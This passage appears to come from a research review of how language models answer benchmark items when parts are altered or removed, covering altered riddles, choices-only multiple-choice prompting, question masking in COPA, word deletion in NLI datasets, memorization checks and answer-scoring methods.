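The most recent comparison with people changes the question but not the instruction. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so the days of the week alone explain the timing.

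Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5% correct on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at about 68% for the models and 66% for the people. More than 90% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there, a mistake Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided. All the models answered without extended reasoning, so these results may underestimate what they can do.

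Reasoning doesn't always solve the problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes how models such as Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3 turned altered puzzles back into the familiar versions. One puzzle resembled the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves discs between pegs. The prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model took this for a typing error and solved the usual puzzle anyway. Its written reasoning showed that it had noticed the instruction and dismissed it, whereas the final answer alone would suggest that it had overlooked the instruction.

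## Answering multiple-choice questions from the choices alone

People who saw an irrelevant instruction could often still guess the task from the two sentences. Language models can do something similar in choices-only prompting, where an experimenter removes the question from a multiple-choice test and shows the model only the answer options. With four options, a model that got no useful information from them would be right about 25% of the time.

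In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer choices from three benchmarks. ARC consists of school science questions, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and in HellaSwag the task is to choose how a short text continues. The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a majority baseline, which always picks the letter that is most often right. LLaMA-2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline.

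HellaSwag's options are unusually revealing because people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. T5-Large, a much smaller model, scored 72.1% on HellaSwag after training on the options alone, but the same kind of training left it close to the baseline on ARC. ARC's options therefore seem to contain few clues that a model can learn from the benchmark's training items. The larger models still beat the baseline on ARC, presumably by using knowledge from pretraining.

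### Testing the explanations

The models might have seen the test items in training and remembered the answers. To check this, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but left all four options blank, filled all four with the right answer, or removed them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then beat the baseline, and this happened just once, by a small margin. The test would miss a model that remembered the wording of the right answer but not its letter, even though remembering the wording could help with choices-only prompts.

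A model might also favour certain options whatever the question, for example by avoiding those that contain "not". To measure such preferences, the researchers showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was correct. They converted the answers into a score by assuming the model would choose at random among the options it had accepted. A model would score 1/2 on an item if it accepted the right option and one wrong one, 0 if it accepted only wrong options, and 1/4 if it rejected all four.

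On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than the scores for all four options together, so comparing options apparently helped the models. For instance, if three numbers are odd and one is even, a model might guess the even one. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, so preferences for individual options may be enough to explain their success there. The comparison leaves out Falcon, which did very badly at judging single options even when it had the question, so the format itself can evidently lower a model's score.

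The last explanation was that models infer the original question from the options. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options, then answer its own question. Accuracy was about the same as with choices-only prompts on ARC and MMLU, and higher for three of the four models on HellaSwag. In 11 of 12 cases, the model's own question helped more than a random question from the test.

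The researchers then read 50 of LLaMA's correct answers on ARC. In 43 cases, at least one option answered the question that LLaMA had written, and 42% of those questions tested the same knowledge as the original. None matched the original's wording exactly, which is some evidence that LLaMA had not memorized the questions word for word.

In another sample of 100 items, LLaMA's question matched the original in 28 cases, was answerable but different in 57, and was unanswerable in 15. A person who answered these questions using Google scored 100%, 29.3% and 0% on the three groups, or about 45% overall. Most of that score came from the 28 matches, since the answerable but different questions were hardly more useful than guessing.

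Some of the failures are especially relevant to masking. In these three, shortened here, the model guessed the topic but reversed the request:

| Original question | Model's guess | Right option | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is least likely to let electricity flow? | Which is the best conductor? | Plastic | Copper |
| Which is not a benefit of microorganisms? | Which is a benefit of bacteria? | They cause food to spoil | They break down waste |
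| When does a chemical change happen? | Which is a physical change? | Dough bakes in an oven | Ice cream melts |

Answer choices can thus reveal a question's topic without revealing the question itself. A model that assumes the most common question about that topic will be wrong whenever the test contains an unusual one.

### Whether models ignore a question they can see

High choices-only accuracy doesn't show that a model ignores the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a design much like BCOPA-CE. They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each closely resembled a wrong option of the other. The two questions in each pair then shared the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one right for each. A model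 that ignored the question could do no better than chance on the resulting 820 items.

Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on these items as on the original datasets. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five solved examples and 0.91 with ten. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that no model owed its rank mainly to shortcuts in the options. That seems right about the ranks, but the order would also stay the same if all the models relied on the options to a similar extent. The share of pairs with both answers right would have been more direct evidence, as it would be for BCOPA-CE.

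### Reasoning about the missing question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models with and without step-by-step reasoning on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. When shown only the choices, all the models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw only the choices, and in at least 25 when they also saw the question. Longer reasoning added little. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option lowered most scores by only a few points.

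The researchers classified the strategies in 180 reasoning traces that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model produced on ARC. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns among the options or guessed what the question was. In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model considered that the question might ask for a metal, but judged a question about renewable resources more likely and chose trees.

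When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched 9% and 13% of the time. In a regression on each benchmark, trying to guess the question did not by itself predict success, so success depended on guessing it correctly.

The contrast between 83% and 9% shows that the guesses and the answers are correlated, but not that the guesses led to the answers. A model that first chose an option for some other reason, and then made up a question to fit it, would produce a similar pattern, because a question invented to fit the right option will often resemble the original, while one invented to fit a wrong option seldom will.

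### Checking the reasoning traces

Balepur and colleagues made three checks on whether the traces say anything useful about how the models chose:

- Models usually kept the same answer when they switched from answering directly to reasoning first, far more often than chance would predict.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked, with over 90% accuracy.
- The researchers altered the options of 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the right answer or inserting "banana" among scientific purposes. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

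A made-up justification could pass the first two checks, since it would also support the answer and need not change it. The third check is stronger, but a banana among scientific purposes is easy to notice, and a model that mentions it might still not mention a slight preference for longer options. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee the traces are faithful, and treat them as "soft evidence".

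Changing the test item can provide better evidence than the trace alone. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine, saying that the other three belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, Gemini picked the glass bottle, as its stated reason would lead one to expect. The same approach could test a guessed question by changing the options so that the guess pointed to a different answer.

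### How much the options add to a score

The options also help models that do have the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared multiple-choice and free answers for 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Free answers usually score lower, partly because they leave no room for a lucky pick among the options, so they defined the excess as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k.

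A_MC is accuracy with k options, and A_FT is accuracy with free answers. Suppose a model gives the right free answer to 60% of the questions. With four options, it would score 70% on average by guessing the rest. If it scores 90%, then E, the difference between these two scores, is 20 points.

Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3 can't have gained that much, because it already scored 77.3% without the options. Working out an answer and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

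Part of the excess, which Raman and colleagues call "exploitation", may be legitimate. Checking whether a proposed number solves an equation is often easier than finding the number, but it still takes knowledge of the subject. A strict automatic grader may also reject some correct free-response answers because of their form. Still, a model that depends on the options will do worse when a user asks an open question.

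They also tried replacing one option with a statement that no other option was correct, which was true for a quarter of the four-option items. When models weren't shown the question, this change cut the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 to 5.3 points. However, the reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, apparently because many suspected a trick, so the smaller lead partly reflects a new bias. Using ten options instead of four, with harder wrong answers, didn't reliably stop models from beating chance either. Raman and colleagues recommend having a model reason before it sees the options, then pick one without further reasoning.

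In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed a different advantage, the model's ability to find the right answer by ruling out just three alternatives. They pooled the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and asked the model to match each question to its answer. On QuALITY, a test with questions about long articles, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only 3 points, while two weaker models lost 24.

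When the researchers kept the longer list but replaced its wrong options with answers to questions about other passages, every model did at least as well as on the ordinary multiple-choice test, so the list's length did not make the task harder. Pooling can occasionally make a second answer correct, but a check by three models flagged only 7.5% of the questions for this.

In this experiment, the weakest models benefited most from the original format, but Raman and colleagues found the largest gains among large models. The two tests remove different kinds of help, since a pooled list still lets a model recognize the right answer and a free-answer test does not. The models in the pooling experiment also answered with little or no reasoning.

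Other comparisons of multiple-choice and free answers suggest that weaker models gain more from the options. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), multiple choice raised accuracy by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found that removing the options lowered the average accuracy of 12 models on medical exam questions from 82.3% to 50.9%. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them. The gain evidently depends on the questions and how the model answers them, as well as on its size.

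Models can also do well without the text that a question is about. RACE is a reading test in which each question refers to a passage. Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages but kept the questions and options. Eleven models then scored 47.1% to 67.4%, compared with 86.6% to 96.3% with the passages. For the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the retained share was 59%. General knowledge, clues in the options and memory of the test could all have contributed to the scores without passages.

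### Restoring a deleted question type

Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked their models to reconstruct the medical questions from the options alone. The two best models reconstructed about a quarter of them, as judged by another language model. They may have inferred some questions and remembered others, but this experiment can't distinguish inference from memory (the next section describes tests for memory). In COPA, a deleted question type should be far easier to restore, because there are only two possibilities and the model still has the premise.

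One COPA item has the premise "The woman hummed to herself" and the alternatives "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous". Even without seeing the question, a reader can infer that it probably asked for the cause, and then choose the good mood. Both alternatives describe states of mind, which people often use to explain behaviour, and nervousness would be a strange result of humming.

A model could work out the question type from the alternatives alone and still need the premise to choose between them. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, the mirrored item has the same alternatives and also asks for a cause, but its premise is that the woman trembled, so the right answer is that she was nervous.

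Accuracy after deletion doesn't distinguish a model that restored the question from one that chose the good mood just because it goes with humming. To see how large the problem can be, let A and B again be the rates at which a model chooses the original answer under the true and the flipped question. If the model correctly guesses the deleted question type on a share t of the items, and treats its guess like a stated question, its accuracy after deletion is about

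D = t · A + (1 − t) · B.

Replacing the question type at random, as Han and Wang did, gives the same formula with t = 1/2. With invented values of 95% for A, 60% for B and 90% for t, the results would be:

| Change to the question | Original answer chosen | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 91.5% | 92% |
| Replaced at random | 77.5% | 61% |
| Flipped on every item | 60% | 22% |

This model's answers depend heavily on the question, but deleting the question lowers its accuracy by only 3.5 points. The drop is even smaller for models that are better at inference, so as models improve, deletion becomes a less informative test of whether they use the question.

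Flipping the question avoids this problem because the prompt still states a question type, so the model doesn't have to guess one. The flipped prompt for the humming item asks what happened as a result, and a model that follows it can't also act on its guess that the question was about the cause. If the model found that neither alternative fit, it could still choose the good mood, so the worded versions of the test offer "neither" as an option.

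BCOPA-CE prevents inference differently, by pairing each premise with both a cause and an effect. The alternatives therefore don't indicate which question the experimenter deleted, and accuracy falls to 50% however good a model is at inference.

On ordinary COPA items, an experimenter could estimate t by deleting the question and having the model say whether it was about a cause or an effect. If the model did no better than chance but still answered the items as accurately as before, it would probably not be inferring the deleted question. If it named the right type nearly every time, unchanged accuracy after deletion would be poor evidence that it ignores the question when the question is present.

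## Removing words from the input: shortcuts or memory

A model that answers correctly after an experimenter deletes part of an item may have worked out what was missing, or it may remember the item from its training text. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate memory from shortcuts by deleting whole classes of words from NLI items.

Such deletions go back to *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021), which removed every noun from MNLI's test items. BERT's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%. For example, BERT correctly answered "contradiction" when the premise had become "To be sure, not all are." and the hypothesis had become "Every single is a."

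Talman and colleagues took such successes as a sign of clues in the dataset. In this pair, though, "not all" and "every single" probably conflict whatever the missing nouns were, so BERT could have reached the answer by inference. The label of "In the other, the beat the." and "The are a better." (neutral) seems harder to infer, but BERT got that right too.

Accuracy fell much further on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. On the first of its three parts, the accuracy of a large RoBERTa fell from 73.8% to 43.7% with nouns removed.

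In the 2026 experiment, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave both datasets to eight large language models and to fine-tuned encoders. A program labelled each word's part of speech, then removed all nouns, removed all verbs, or kept only nouns and verbs. The last change removes adjectives and adverbs as well as function words such as "the", "no" and "every".

### Retained share

The systems start from different accuracies, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare their retained shares:

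R = 100 · (s_changed − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on complete items, s_changed is accuracy after the deletion, and c is chance, which is 33.3% with three labels. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on complete MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns, so

R = 100 · (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 72%.

R is unreliable for a system that scores only slightly above chance on complete items. On the third part of ANLI, RoBERTa scored 45.5%, about 12 points above chance, so a one-point change in accuracy after the deletion would move R by about eight points. Averaging over ANLI's three parts reduces this problem.

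### Centred accuracy

Deleting words can also make a model favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of complete MNLI items and to 87% of items with the nouns deleted. Its raw accuracy implies a retained share of only 22%, but the scores it gave the three answers still contained more information than its choices.

Centred accuracy recovers some of this information. For each kind of deletion, the experimenters calculate the average score of each answer over all items. They subtract these averages from an item's scores, then pick the answer with the highest result. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, and for one item they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

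| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for this item | −3.0 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Average score over all items | −3.2 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Difference | +0.2 | −0.1 | +1.5 |

The model would answer "neutral", as it does for nearly every item. But "contradiction" scores much higher here than it usually does, so centring changes the answer to "contradiction". Centring doesn't require the correct answers. By this measure, DeepSeek retained 49% of its above-chance accuracy.

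Centred accuracy measures what a model's scores can still distinguish, while raw accuracy measures the answers a user would get. For example, if deleting COPA's question made a model choose alternative 1 more often, raw accuracy could fall even though the model's scores still distinguished the related event. Centring assumes that no answer should be chosen much more often than the others, which is reasonable for MNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, and for COPA, where the position of the right alternative is random.

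### The difference between the datasets

These are the shares that each system retained without nouns, in per cent:

| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 (with reasoning) | 43 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |

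The systems that answer directly retained 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference on MNLI. The two OLMo models, which had the same training data, were only two points apart there. Mistral's 36% is based on raw accuracy, so a preference for one answer may have lowered it.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. It is hard to say whether reasoning was the cause, because the result comes from one model and is based on raw accuracy on 400 items per task.

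### Looking for signs of memory

MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might do well on it because they remember it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reasoned that deleting words should then reduce accuracy less on items in the training text than on other items. If models were using shortcuts instead, deletions should reduce accuracy least on items with clues in the hypothesis, whether or not the models had seen those items.

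They looked for signs of memory in three ways. They had Qwen3.8 guess a hidden word in each item, measured the probability two models assigned to the rarest words, and searched the public training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact 13-token matches. MNLI did not stand out in any of these tests. The search found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first part but only 21% of MNLI's, although models did far better on MNLI than on ANLI when nouns were removed.

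Items whose premises appeared in the training text had no clear advantage over other items in the same dataset either. Of 80 comparisons between the two groups, seven showed a difference at the 95% confidence level, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to do so by chance.

This is limited evidence against memory. Many of ANLI's premises come from Wikipedia, so a model may have been trained on the passage but not on the test item. The search found only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses, too few to compare. An exact search also misses reworded copies, which can still raise scores, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out.

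The evidence for shortcuts is more direct. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses answered 54.3% of MNLI items correctly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called those items easy and the rest hard. When they removed nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones. When they kept only nouns and verbs, it lost more on the easy items. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes negation words such as "no" and "never", which are among MNLI's best-known clues.

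Qwen3.8 and the smaller OLMo model showed the same reversal, but the other models did not show it on MNLI. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items without nouns. Its training data are not public, so memory could still explain part of its success there.

### New items in an old style

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new test items to rule out memory of the existing ones. Most premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote hypotheses for them, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its known clues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the experimenters kept only items whose labels matched the intended answer. This left 168 MNLI-style items, 148 items written to avoid the clues, and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

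The models scored 93% to 100% on the complete items in the first two groups. After the deletions, they retained these shares:

| Deletion | MNLI-style items | Items without the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models retained more performance on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were removed, but the order reversed for all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs. No model could have remembered these items, so the pattern seen on MNLI can occur without memory of particular items.

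However, the models may have learned MNLI's style from its training set, which is also online. The new items rule out memory of the answers but not this broader exposure. The two groups also differ in more than their clues. For example, the hypotheses without clues are longer. Most items had a label from only one volunteer. Since keeping only nouns and verbs also removes adjectives and adverbs, the reversal doesn't isolate the effect of negation words.

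Models that can exploit shortcuts can evidently also answer without the known ones, since they score high on complete items that lack those clues. A high retained share on MNLI therefore doesn't show that they need shortcuts.

Models can also rely on general knowledge. BioASQ pairs yes/no questions about biomedicine with passages of evidence. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance ability to rank "yes" questions above "no" questions. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorized the test, and a classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models probably knew many of the facts already.

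### Whether memory survives a changed item

It is also unclear whether memory makes a model more robust. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that performance on memorized text collapses after small changes, while performance based on more general learning declines gradually. If so, similar losses on seen and unseen items would still be evidence against memory, and so would keeping a high share of performance after words are removed.

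Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested memory by putting test items into the training text of some models but not others. One copy of an item was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. But on WinoGrande, a set of paired sentences similar to the Winograd Schema Challenge, the models did worse on memorized items presented in a new format than on items they had never seen. They also did worse on the twins of memorized items, in which a small change makes the other answer right. These models had only one or eight billion parameters, and larger ones might use what they memorized more flexibly.

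The result for twins suggests that memorization could also affect results on flipped COPA questions. A model that repeats a memorized answer after the question changes would look like one that doesn't use the question. New items would prevent this confusion. BCOPA-CE alone is not enough, because half of its correct answers come from COPA's public test set.

### Checking whether a deletion matters

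Accuracy can also stay the same after a deletion because the deleted part was unnecessary. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) describe how to check this before testing any model. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, which the solver uses to translate new phrases.

The Question Damage Score of example j is

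D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example j.

A question needs a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In one puzzle, about the ancient Indian language Pali, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"). Two of the puzzle's eight questions need this word, so deleting that example damages at least those two. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero.

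Majmudar and Filatova deleted the example with the highest score from each puzzle and told three models to answer "N/A" if they lacked information. Average scores on the puzzles the models attempted fell by 1.8 points for GPT-5.4, 4.3 for Gemini 3 Flash and 8.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Small drops were likely, because most questions didn't depend on the deleted example. If a deletion damages two questions out of eight, the score can fall by at most 25 points.

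The models also rarely declined to answer. Gemini scored 88% on the Pali puzzle (seven of eight questions) both before and after the deletion, so it must have answered at least one of the two *hoti* questions correctly without the only example of the word. It may have learned some Pali in training, or it may have guessed that a sentence linking "king" and "god" needed an "is".

The score can also overstate the damage, because it counts each form of a word as a separate word. Only the third example contains *samano*, "philosopher", but a solver could construct it from the plural *samane* and the ending of other singular nouns. Majmudar and Filatova therefore had the models judge whether the altered puzzles were still solvable. Gemini classified 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles as unsolvable.

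A masking test can similarly check whether the answer to each item depends on the question type. A program can't determine this for COPA by matching words, because the items rely on everyday knowledge that they don't state. The experimenter could instead have people answer the flipped questions, use their answers to identify the items that depend on the question type, and report the effect of masking on those items separately.

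### When the scored options are not the model's answer

Comparing only the probabilities of the permitted answers can hide the effect of an instruction, as it probably did in the 2022 experiment with negated prompts. This method also returns a choice even when the model would have written something else.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was an answer letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but the scoring method still turned them into a forecast.

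Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at distinguishing questions that a reader got right from those it got wrong. Their AUC, which is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking, averaged 0.49. The AUC rose to 0.62 when Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". Deleting the quoted instruction also stopped these models from starting their replies with a letter, so the instruction had a strong effect that the forecast scores did not reflect.

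The opposite error is also possible, because scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to the answer options can make it look far more sensitive to an instruction than its written answers are. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested Gemma-2 on school science questions with 12 versions of the instructions. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was only half a point.

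If the question is deleted from a COPA test, a model's most likely output might be a request to know which question to answer. Suppose the model gives that reply a probability of 90%, alternative 1 0.2%, and alternative 2 0.1%. The scoring method would still record a choice of alternative 1, so unchanged accuracy would not show that the model had detected the missing question.

Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers and reading the model's unrestricted output. A low total is a warning, but the scores can still be useful. On trivia questions, the tiny probabilities of "True" and "False" still separated the Qwen3 models' right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.86.

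Starting the model's reply with "The answer is Alternative" would probably make it name one of the two alternatives. Unlike the closing sentence in Roemmele and Gordon's prompt, these words don't reveal the question type. But they also prevent replies that point out the missing question, so the experimenter should collect unrestricted answers as well.
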